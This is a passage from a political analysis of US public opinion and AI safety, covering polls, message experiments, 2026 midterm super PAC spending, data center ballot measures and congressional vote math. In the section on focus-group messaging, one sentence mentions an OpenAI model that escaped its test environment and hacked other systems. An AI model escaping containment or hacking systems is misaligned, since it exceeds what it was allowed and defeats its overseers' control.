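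In an even clearer example from the same poll, respondents chose between pairs of policies, one of which was a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than existing systems.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation or a ban | No regulation: 17% | Ban: 63% |
| No regulation or safety guardrails | No regulation: 8% | Guardrails: 78% |
| A ban or safety guardrails | Ban: 21% | Guardrails: 66% |

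Advocates of a ban could truthfully report that 63% of voters chose one, including 56% of Republicans, and opponents that only 21% did, including 18% of Republicans. The last row better measures what voters want, because hardly anyone in Congress proposes no rules at all.

One-sided questions can also make the parties look more united than they are, so a pollster who wants to show bipartisan support can ask about something few people would oppose. If 86% of all voters agree with a statement and the parties are the same size, the gap between them cannot exceed 28 points, even if every Democrat agrees. The gap on the off switch was 5 points.

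Pollsters who advocate a position can still produce good data. The AI Policy Institute published its full questions, including the ones that made a ban look unpopular. Toscano and Stone work for an institute that has campaigned against preemption, but they tried to word their questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry. Pollsters without a position on AI also find that most people want caution. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025) reported majorities for caution "across the board," though Democrats were more likely than Republicans to choose it.

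### The polls and the four tests

The first test of an identity marker is whether party predicts opinion, and AI partly meets it. In 2026, how people vote helps predict whether they trust AI companies or think AI's risks are very serious. It is much less helpful for predicting whether they want safety rules, because most people in both parties do. These comparisons do not adjust for education or work.

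For the second test, pollsters would have to compare the party gap among people who follow politics with the gap among people who do not. The nearest substitute here is Politico's comparison of MAGA and non-MAGA voters. MAGA voters were the least willing to put safety ahead of beating China, which is consistent with their following Trump's lead. But they may have held that view before he took a position, and devoted supporters do not necessarily pay close attention to policy.

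The third test is whether opinions move when leaders change sides. Pew's data from before and after the change of president show that party opinions can move quickly, but the change was in who held power, not in a leader's view of AI. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it may be able to check how many of the same people changed their answers.

None of these polls included the fourth test, which is to ask people to guess a stranger's party from his view of AI. Questions about which party is better on AI come closest, because people who see no difference between the parties have little basis for a guess. In the 1960 survey on race that Carmines and Stimson used, more than half of respondents saw no difference. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, only 29% saw no difference on AI or had no opinion. The true share is probably higher, because Quinnipiac counted "no difference" only when people volunteered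 it. When Annenberg offered "about the same" as an answer on Harris and Trump, 24% chose it for AI regulation, more than for any other issue.

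## Experiments on political messages about AI

Polls can show that Republicans and Democrats have moved apart on AI, but not whether their leaders caused it. Axios reported a growing party gap in OpenAI's reputation. Republicans may have warmed to the company because Trump did, or because more of them were using ChatGPT. In his account of the survey by Borwein and her colleagues, Dolan writes that voters who fit AI into old political arguments tend to adopt the views of their chosen leaders. That may be true, but the survey cannot show it because it did not vary what any leader said.

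In an experiment, researchers randomly choose which message each person receives. The groups are then alike on average in party, education and everything else, so if their opinions differ afterward, the message is the likely cause.

### Three speeches about AI and jobs

For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy just before the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned about 8,100 respondents to read one of three short speeches by a fictitious politician, while the other 3,304 read no speech.

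The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and more wealth for "tech tycoons," and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the speech they received correctly before continuing, so the results show how people respond once they have taken in a message, but many voters never take one in.

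The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene on AI and automation, and whether people would sign one of three petitions that matched the speeches. Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows each speech's effect on those figures, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wants intervention, all countries | Wants intervention, US only | Would sign a petition, all countries | Would sign a petition, US only |
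|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −5.7 | −3.0 | −5.1 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +2.8* | −3.5 | −5.1 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +6.3 | +0.8* | +2.4* |

*Not statistically significant.

The pessimistic speech persuaded people that politicians should act, but it did not make them noticeably more willing to act themselves. The balanced speech also raised demand for intervention but made people less willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why politicians said so little about AI in 2024. That explanation may be out of date, since leaders of both parties were arguing about AI in public by September 2026.

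Willingness to sign is also a weak measure. Only about 3% of the sample went on to sign a petition on Change.org, and the researchers could not match those signatures to the speeches.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) raises a similar doubt about warnings of extinction, arguing that they may be a poor way to mobilize the public. It finds little strong evidence that a well-known statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, increased interest in regulation. Battiston and colleagues tested only a threat to jobs, which is more familiar than extinction but less grave, so a speech about catastrophe could have a larger or smaller effect than the one they found.

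The speeches brought people's views closer together. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech raised worry about job losses mostly among people who started out optimistic. Among people willing to sign something, the balanced speech raised the share who chose the balanced petition by 6.1 points. Battiston and colleagues call this a fall in polarization, by which they mean that fewer people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition, not that the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. Exceptions included people over 65, among whom the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points.

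None of the speeches named a party. When the researchers asked whether the survey seemed politically slanted, 84% of people said no, and the rest were evenly divided between left and right, whichever speech they had read. This suggests that a promise to protect workers from AI did not sound partisan in late 2024. It is only indirect evidence about whether people infer a stranger's party from his view of AI, because the question was about the survey, not the politician.

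About two months later, the researchers reinterviewed 2,991 of the same people and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. A single speech by an unknown politician is easier to forget than a message a president repeats every week.

### Changing the messenger

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. Neither speaker was identified with a party, so the result is weak evidence of how far Trump could shift opinion.

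Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed an experiment closer to that question. They preregistered it, recording their plans before collecting the data. In a representative US survey, they randomly varied the content and source of media messages about AI, then measured support for regulation. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, but not catastrophe. The abstract describes the design but gives no results.

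Toscano and Stone left the speakers' names off the quotations in their poll. They could have measured the effect of the names on responses by showing the names to a random half of the sample.

Political consultants also test messages, mostly to find out what works for a client. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservatives and liberals reacted to messages about AI risk. One story in favor of safety guardrails worked with men and women of both ideologies. It began with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to catastrophe. But the groups were not randomized, so nobody can tell how much the order mattered, or whether the story would still work if Trump attacked it.

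Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) comes closer to testing party labels. The firm tested messages for gubernatorial candidates. A message that people, not machines, should make important decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights raised support by 1.9 points. One calling for a candidate to "stand up to Trump and his billionaire donors" over data centers raised it by 0.6 points. The two messages also covered different subjects, so the gap may not be due to the mention of Trump.

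Blue Rose Research's other report, *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), combined experiments on more than 1,000 videos. Populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One promised a guaranteed new job to anyone who lost theirs to AI. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, dismissed the report in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) as "a Democratic Party messaging document." That fairly describes its purpose, but a randomized test can still be a good guide to what wins votes for Democrats. The report doesn't show whether the same videos reduce Republicans' support for AI safety rules, which a campaign has little reason to measure.

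### Accusing the messenger of bias

If voters judge a message partly by its sender, critics can weaken a warning by attacking the people who give it, as Cruz and Sacks attacked AI safety groups. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this kind of attack, with ChatGPT as the target.

They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT then tried to change each person's mind in a conversation of three rounds. Before it began, the researchers randomly showed people one of four screens:

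- a blank screen;
- a general caution that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to prevent it;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data favored the other party;
- the same warning, plus facts about Sam Altman's politics and a photograph of him with a politician from the other party.

In the last group, Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help reelect Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

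On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points among people who saw the blank screen and by 0.86 among people who saw the warning about Altman. That warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%, and the warning without Altman reduced it by 23%. The share of people who fully reversed their view was 34.4% after the blank screen and 22.1% after the strongest warning.

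The general caution had no detectable effect, which suggests that the accusation of favoring the other party caused the damage. However, the randomized studies in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a warning helped people resist persuasion, so the wording probably matters too.

People who saw the strongest warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more than the others. DiGiuseppe and Robison found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, or between strong and weak partisans, in how much the warnings reduced persuasion.

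Like the warning about Altman, the accusations against AI safety groups use facts about donations and associates to suggest that the messenger sides with the other party. If the effect were the same size, a Republican who heard that a Biden donor had paid for a warning about AI would still find the warning persuasive, but about a quarter less so.

The effect could easily be larger or smaller for AI safety advocates than it was for ChatGPT. It could be larger because nobody can yet check a prediction of catastrophe, so listeners have to rely more on their trust in the speaker than they do when ChatGPT offers evidence about rent control. Republicans would also hear the accusation from politicians they like rather than from a survey. It could be smaller because the researchers gave their warning moments before the conversation, while a voter might hear about effective altruism months before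 she hears a scientist testify and never connect the two. Human advocates can also answer the charge or ask a conservative to speak in their place.

### How far a party cue can move voters

The best guide here to the effect of a party's position on a bill, as distinct from an attack on a messenger, comes from trade policy. For *Uncertain Signals* (2025), Ma and Miles told 964 people in March 2023 about an imaginary free trade agreement between the United States and Britain. One group read only the description. The others also read that most Democrats, most Republicans, or most members of both parties in Congress supported or opposed the agreement.

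| What people read | Change in support for the agreement |
|---|---|
| Their own party opposes it | −22 points |
| Both parties oppose it | −15 points |
| The other party supports it | −10 points |
| Their own party supports it, both parties support it, or the other party opposes it | No significant change |

Only the discouraging cues had an effect. Ma and Miles accept that this may be because about 80% of respondents supported the agreement, which left little room for an increase.

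AI safety rules, like a trade agreement, are complicated and popular. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 64% of Republicans preferred a formal safety review of new models to light oversight. If party cues worked as they did on trade, that support would fall to 42% if Republicans learned that most Republicans in Congress opposed the review, and to 54% if they learned that most Democrats supported it. In that case, a bill could become known as a Democratic idea and still keep a narrow majority of Republican voters.

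These figures are probably toward the high end of the likely range. Ma and Miles used a panel of volunteers, and in a second survey that July, the cues worked again on a trade agreement with Japan but had no significant effect on a tax cut or a change to youth employment rules. They suspect that opposition to a trade deal makes people afraid of losing out, while anyone can work out whether a tax cut for households earning under $100,000 applies to them. Few voters would expect to lose their job because of a safety test, although a politician could tell them that the test would help China.

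In an Oxford master's thesis, Berry showed people hypothetical tweets about rules for online speech and found that cues from party leaders had no consistent effect. Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about those rules, so they may have learned little from the tweets.

### The experiment that would settle the question

No published experiment appears to have tested whether linking an AI safety proposal to Trump, the Democrats or effective altruism changes support for it. Wang (2026) planned a related trial in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*. Some participants would reflect on an economic group they belong to, others on a cultural group, and the rest on neither. All would then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI. The trial could show whether people see AI as an economic or a cultural issue, but it includes no party cue.

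Wang's experiment is also small, with a target of 600 to 800 people. A sample of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if the difference is at least about 0.24 standard deviations, which is slightly larger than the 0.22 effect of DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning. Wang registered the experiment in August with a closing date of November 1, and the registry lists no results.

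In a direct test, researchers would describe the same proposal to everyone, such as requiring companies to let the government check their most advanced models for catastrophic dangers before release. They would then randomly assign people to one of seven groups. Each sentence in the table is true or nearly true, so the researchers would not need to deceive respondents.

| Group | Sentence added to the proposal | What it would help to show |
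|---|---|---|
| No label | None | How much support the proposal has by itself |
| Trump against | President Trump has called the danger a hoax | Whether Republicans follow him away from the proposal |
| Trump in favor | The Trump administration already tests some models | Whether he could also raise their support |
| Democrats in favor | Leading Senate Democrats want mandatory testing | Whether a Democratic label is enough to put Republicans off |
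| Both parties | A Republican and a Democrat sponsor a testing bill | Whether a joint label avoids the loss |
| Effective altruism | Effective altruist donors fund groups that want testing | Whether the movement's name does harm |
| Other donors | Wealthy donors fund groups that want testing | Whether people object to any rich donor |

The researchers should ask people how likely they think it is that AI will cause mass harm, as well as whether they support the proposal. If Trump's opposition lowered Republicans' support for testing but not their fear of a catastrophe, they would be deferring to him about the remedy, and might quickly support testing again if he changed his mind. If their fear fell too, they would have less reason to listen to the next warning.

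Researchers could measure action by giving participants a link for writing to a member of Congress and recording which group each click came from. They could also ask a separate sample to guess the party of someone who supports the proposal, which is the fourth test of an identity marker. Interviewing everyone again after two months would show whether the effects last longer than those of the speeches about jobs.

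The study would not be unusually expensive. If support started at 64%, about 380 Republicans per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop. Seven groups, each with 380 Republicans and 380 Democrats, would total about 5,300 people, less than half the number Battiston and colleagues surveyed. Detecting a 5-point drop would take about 1,500 Republicans per group.

Many Republicans have already heard what Trump thinks about AI. If his words have changed their minds, they will give the same answer whether or not the survey states his position, and the experiment will understate his influence. Researchers could reduce this problem by first asking how closely people follow politics and whether they know Trump's position. Republicans who do not know it would give the clearest measure of how hearing it affects opinion, but they may also be the least likely to hear it outside a survey.

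## The 2026 midterm elections as a test

The midterms of November 3, 2026, were the first general election in which rival groups spent heavily to elect candidates who shared their views on AI. An election is a messier test than an experiment because voters choose candidates for many reasons besides AI. But campaign filings show which party each side of the AI dispute supported, and advertisements show what candidates thought would win votes. In 41 local contests, people also voted directly on data centers.

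### Three kinds of AI super PAC

Much of the money came from super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the biggest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its Democratic arm is Think Big, and its Republican arm is American Mission.

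A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. It also has a super PAC for each party: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the network, Gage reports. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, and that Amodei personally gave the super PACs $1 million.

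Two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, mostly attacked Republicans they considered too close to the industry. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI workers and unions of teachers and professors. Rob Flaherty, one of the leaders of Tomorrow Together, worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign.

Gage puts total spending at $72.3 million, based on federal election filings up to November 6. Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million, while Public First, its allies and the populist groups together spent $44.4 million. Stan cites a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

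*These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites filings showing that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by late October. Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Their support for candidates was more balanced. Of the two candidates listed as receiving more than $1 million in support from these groups, one was a Democrat and the other was Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican.

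Both large networks were therefore trying to win allies in each party. The populist groups had less reason to, since most of their targets were Republicans.

### Results by party

| Group | What it did | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed Republicans in competitive races | None | Graham, Flint, Buckhout |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI ally | Backed Republicans for the Senate | None | Collins, Rogers, Hinson, Marshall |
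| Public First | Backed Democrats | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks, Wiener | None |
| Public First | Backed Republicans | Ricketts | De La Cruz, Marques, Singer, Mealer |
| Populist groups | Attacked Republicans | None | Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan, Flint, Feely, Buckhout |
| Populist groups | Attacked a Democrat | None | Gomez |

Most of these results come from Gage's guide for the Higher Ground Institute, which is active in these fights. News reports support the overall pattern but make some of the records look less impressive.

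Gage credits the populist groups with beating all 11 of their targets. Both groups attacked Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the list contains only ten people. Flint, Buckhout and Marshall also each appear twice in the table, once as a loss for the industry and once as a success for the populists.

Whether Leading the Future lost every competitive race depends on how one counts them. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the network spent its $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina on her primary. Gage also lists a win for Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, separately from the network's wins in safe seats. If his race was competitive, the network won at least one competitive race.

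Public First's Democrats won in November, but its largest bet, the New York assemblyman Alex Bores, had already lost a June primary. White reports that it also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win his Republican primary in Alabama and $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts's Republican primary in Nebraska. Marques lost in November, but White lists no spending by the network on him after the primary, so his loss doesn't show that Public First failed to persuade general election voters.

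Both networks had looked far more successful during the primaries. At one point, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries and only one had lost, CNBC reported. Every candidate Public First supported except Bores had won. Groups can easily build such a record by backing candidates who would win anyway, and White concluded after the election that crypto and AI super PACs had done this.

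### A wave that hides most effects

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. Gioino (2026) reported in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that they also took the governorships of Texas and Ohio, and Fortune noted that Mississippi elected its first Democratic senator in 44 years. In such a year, any group that attacks Republicans will look effective, whatever its advertisements are about.

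White's list of competitive races shows how much party mattered. By the morning after the election, news organizations had called 12 competitive races in which crypto or AI groups had spent money, and Republicans had lost 11 of them. At that rate of defeat, a group that opposed nine Republicans chosen at random would have had about a 46% chance of seeing all nine lose. Luck and a wave against the party could therefore largely explain why all nine Republicans the populist groups opposed lost.

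Jimmy Gomez, the Democrat on their list, is the only target whose defeat the wave cannot explain, because he was an incumbent who lost in an excellent year for his party. Guardrails Alliance may have hurt him, though a single House race in Los Angeles is weak evidence.

A better test of party alignment is to compare Republicans supported by AI safety groups with similar Republicans who were not. One of Public First's five Republicans won, compared with none of the seven in the table whom pro-industry groups supported. But the winner, Ricketts, had other advantages, including the $13.5 million that a network of crypto super PACs spent against his opponent, the independent Dan Osborn. Republicans Ken Paxton in Texas and Bryan Steil in Wisconsin also lost, in races where White lists only crypto money.

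Wins and losses are too crude a measure for this comparison. A candidate who loses by two points in a district where similar Republicans lose by six has done well. Researchers would need to subtract Trump's 2024 margin in each district from the Republican candidate's margin, then compare candidates with and without safety money in similar seats, separating incumbents from challengers. No published analysis appears to have done this, and the results would still be uncertain because the networks chose their candidates partly for their chances of winning.

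Even a good comparison might not measure how much AI safety appeals to voters. According to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026), the television and digital advertisements of Public First and Leading the Future largely avoided AI. Many voters in Texas or Alabama probably never learned that a Republican on their ballot had the support of people who wanted stricter AI rules, so they could hardly have rejected him for it.

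### Some more telling races

In Michigan, Mike Rogers, the Trump ally who had called in September for slower AI development, lost the Senate race to the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed. The loss is weak evidence that a Republican gains nothing by worrying about AI, because voters who shared the worry could choose a candidate with more ambitious proposals. El-Sayed wanted a ban on superintelligence and a new federal agency for AI, and he called AI the most important issue of the election. Rogers also had just over $1 million in support from the pro-AI Alliance for a Better Future, and help from groups linked to Elon Musk, which El-Sayed used against him. A voter who had missed Rogers's September remark could reasonably have taken him for the industry's candidate.

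In Florida's 25th District, the AI networks' party choices were reversed. Leading the Future backed Moskowitz, the Democrat, and Public First backed Scott Singer, the Republican. Moskowitz won. If AI had decided the race, the candidate backed by the safety network should have had the advantage. The result fits a year in which party mattered much more than a candidate's backers in the AI industry.

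**South Carolina.** Leading the Future spent more on Senator Darline Graham, who was filling the seat of her late brother, Lindsey, than on any other candidate in a competitive general election. Counts of its spending range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million. Graham had said in a debate that "we need to build data centers," and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and made a website with that name. Graham lost in a normally safe Republican state. The nickname may have hurt her, but Republicans also lost Senate seats in Kansas and Iowa.

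**New York's 12th District.** The wave did not affect the contest between Bores and Micah Lasher because it was a Democratic primary. Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Fortune (2026) reported that groups favoring AI safety spent $19 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him. Lasher won, but he had also campaigned on AI safety, and on election night he promised to take no cues from either company's side. The two leading Democrats thus agreed on the goal, as one would expect if AI were joining the existing party division, although Manhattan is among the most liberal places in the country.

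Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia, whose AI bill the White House had helped to kill, won his contest for the state Senate in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). June elections in Utah are primaries, so he was appealing to Republicans. He campaigned against AI super PACs and technology oligarchs and said he would keep working on AI policy. A local politician can win for many reasons, but his victory is better evidence than Rogers's defeat of what Republican voters will tolerate, because they chose him after he had publicly defied the White House over AI safety for months.

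### Forty of 41 data center measures

The local ballot measures are the best evidence that one dispute about AI crosses party lines. Gage and Trapnell (2026) reported in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that voters in ten states voted against data centers in 40 of 41 measures. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four Ohio communities, including Defiance and Conneaut, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, and five others, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans.

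Some of the measures were only advisory, while one in Wisconsin gave voters a say over any development costing more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centers.

According to Fortune, the average margin was 49 points, or roughly 75% to 25%. A majority that large usually needs votes from both parties. If 60% of a town's voters are Republicans and everyone else votes against data centers, the measure can reach 75% only if at least 58% of the Republicans do too. In a mostly Democratic town, the share of Republicans needed would be much lower, and nobody appears to have published the results by party. The sample is also skewed, since local measures tend to reach the ballot where people are already angry.

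Politicians in Washington are further apart on data centers. Before the election, Rouhandeh's magazine, *Newsweek*, rated every member of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on several AI issues. Results were mixed on most issues, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If voters come to follow their leaders, as they eventually did on abortion, Republicans in these towns should become friendlier to data centers. If they keep voting as they did in November, Republican members of Congress will have a reason to move toward their voters' position instead.

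None of this measures fear of catastrophe, since residents may object only to the water use or the noise.

### The exit poll and the Democratic advertisements

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in how they voted, according to Gage. In *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*, Mathis (2026) reports the same percentage from *Time*. Chow (2026) concluded in the *Time* article *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centers had helped Democrats.

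The figure shows that AI was no longer a niche subject. But it combines AI with data centers, so someone worried about bioweapons and someone worried about electric bills count the same. It also doesn't show which side these voters took. Someone who wants more data centers for the jobs could call them a major factor and vote Republican. Neither Gage nor Mathis breaks the figure down by party, so it can't show whether AI mattered more to Democrats. Voters can also name many major factors, and most voters probably would have chosen the same party without any dispute about AI.

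Democratic campaigns did much more to make AI a partisan issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found messages about technology companies in paid Democratic media in 136 races for Congress and governor, which cost about $60 million by some estimates. The group had found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. A Nevada advertisement linked Governor Joe Lombardo to Trump's rich donors, such as Musk. Another in Arizona tied Representative Eli Crane to Jeff Bezos and handouts for data centers, and one in North Carolina attacked Buckhout for being supported by an AI super PAC.

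Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wanted Democrats to run on this message, calls the campaigns' decisions "profound and decisive." It argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them, so more than 130 campaigns are unlikely to be wrong. That is reasonable up to a point, but campaigns also copy each other. Spending averages about $440,000 per race, which buys little television in a large state. A similar message did little to help candidates in Blue Rose Research's tests.

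Most of the advertisements were about the cost of living or corruption. Tech Oversight found some candidates who warned of AI's dangers, but it presents such warnings as one of several newer approaches. After months of these advertisements, a voter might well guess that someone who attacks technology billionaires is a Democrat, but it is less clear that she would guess the same about someone who fears losing control of AI.

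Republicans sent their own cue in Kansas, where Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement supporting Senator Roger Marshall. The ad praised AI and warned that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit." It presented regulation as a project of the left and did not mention Republicans, such as Hawley, who also want it. Marshall lost, but the message may be more useful in a Republican primary than it was in the general election.

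### What Republicans may conclude

Some Republicans saw the results as a reason to change course. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, argued that his party had lost ground on AI safety. In *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026), he urged Republicans to regain it by 2028 by putting Trump's AI accord into law, presumably the statement Trump signed with technology executives in September. On November 11, Hawley endorsed a national moratorium on data centers. *Politico*, as quoted by Mathis, described him as the "highest-ranking Republican" to do so.

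Husted's defeat seems more discouraging, though it is weak evidence of how a Republican who has supported mandatory testing for years would fare. Husted had welcomed data centers to Ohio as lieutenant governor, then sponsored a bill to stop them from raising other customers' electric bills. Skeptical groups still spent more against him than against any other candidate, and his opponent, Sherrod Brown, called him "the face of data centers." A Republican who is thinking of supporting safety rules might expect similar treatment, but Husted changed his position late, and his bill was about electricity prices.

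Public First's record could also discourage them. Most of the Republicans it backed lost, and a Republican senator may conclude that its support helps little when his party is unpopular. The network's donors might draw a similar conclusion and give more of their money to Democrats. That shift would do more than the defeats themselves to make AI safety a Democratic cause, because the network is one of the few large sources of campaign money for Republicans who favor safeguards.

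Republicans could still compete on the issue. In a poll described in *'Smart Republicans Are Terrified'* (Winsor, 2026), 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of big technology companies, social media and AI. Before the election, Winsor interviewed five Democratic strategists and pollsters, who all wanted their party to be more aggressive, and he described Hawley as a threat to outflank the Democrats in 2028. Democrats had that worry before they ran most of their advertisements. A repeat of the poll would show whether the campaign had won over any of the 62%.

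## What polarization would cost, and whether it could help

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. Until then, a federal AI safety law needs his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Those votes will be harder to find if voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

### How many Republicans a safety bill needs

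Democrats had won at least 258 House seats by November 22, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Later results raised the total to 260, with two Louisiana runoffs undecided. In the Senate, the Democratic caucus will have 56 members, including two independents, and Republicans will have 44.

| What Democrats want to do | House votes needed | House Republicans needed | Senate votes needed | Senate Republicans needed |
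|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill under the current rules | 218 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Pass a bill without the filibuster | 218 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| Override a veto | 290 | 30 | 67 | 11 |

These figures assume that every member votes and every Democrat votes yes. In the House, a bill could lose 42 Democrats and still pass without Republican votes. In the Senate, under the current rules, a bill needs one more Republican vote for each Democrat who defects.

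Finding four Republican senators looks possible. Thune and Cruz have been negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk, and Hawley has sponsored one. John Kennedy of Louisiana proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to give people a way to shut down their systems. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the Senate blocked it in September. But the four have not united behind any one bill.

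Overriding a veto would take a quarter of the Senate's Republicans and about one in six of those in the House. As a rough estimate, if Republicans in the new Congress divided as those in Anusha Mathur's June count did, about 6 senators and 25 representatives would be critical of AI, too few in either chamber. Adding those with mixed views brings the totals to about 13 and 52. An override is therefore conceivable, but it would require Republicans with mixed views of AI to defy their own president.

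Before the midterms, Democrats needed 13 Republican senators to end a filibuster and 20 to override a veto. They need fewer after the election, but some of the Republicans most likely to help are gone. Susan Collins of Maine and Jon Husted lost, and Thom Tillis retired. Most of the remaining Republicans represent states that Trump won easily, where a senator has more to fear from a primary challenger than from a Democrat.

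Changing the Senate's rules would not get around the veto (Independent Voter News, *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?*, 2026). Schumer, who beat Van Hollen in the leadership vote on December 1, has not said whether he would abolish the filibuster (Mesa, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, 2026). Budget reconciliation bills need only 51 votes, but they must deal with spending and taxes. Congress could probably use one to fund a testing office, though not to make companies submit to its tests.

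Mesa also describes a smaller reform from the Oregon Democrat Jeff Merkley and the Montana Republican Steve Daines. It would keep the 60-vote threshold for most bills but let bipartisan ones pass with a simple majority. A Democrat writing an AI bill would then have a strong reason to look for Republican partners. But the reform itself needs 67 votes, and Daines is about to retire.

Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, but Giella suggests he might have to reconsider for AI bills because they have support in both parties. Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, according to Ed Mills, a policy analyst quoted in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it left Section 230 in place, and Congress overrode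 him 322–87 in the House and 81–13 in the Senate. But he had just lost an election and had only weeks left in office, so Republicans had less to fear from him than they will in 2027.

If no Republican will vote for a Democratic safety bill, one could not realistically become law before 2029. Even then, Democrats would have to win the presidency and either gain four Senate seats or abolish the filibuster. In September, Basu expected deadlock to last until about 2029, whichever party won Congress. That is a long delay because the leading companies release new models every few months.

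### Rules that change with the president

Without a law, federal oversight of AI depends on executive orders. Biden signed his main AI order, which set reporting requirements for developers, on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that Trump's AI Action Plan, released that July, put innovation ahead of guardrails.

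The federal office that tests AI models has changed names twice. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security. By December 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). The office kept testing models after the first change removed the word "safety," so that change did less damage than it had seemed likely to do.

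Trump then moved partway back toward oversight. On June 2, 2026, he signed an order that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called a "marked change" from his hands-off approach. The order set up a voluntary partnership to find and fix weaknesses in software and encouraged developers to give the government early access to their models, but it expressly disclaimed any plan to require licenses. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that the government would have up to 30 days to assess a model before release.

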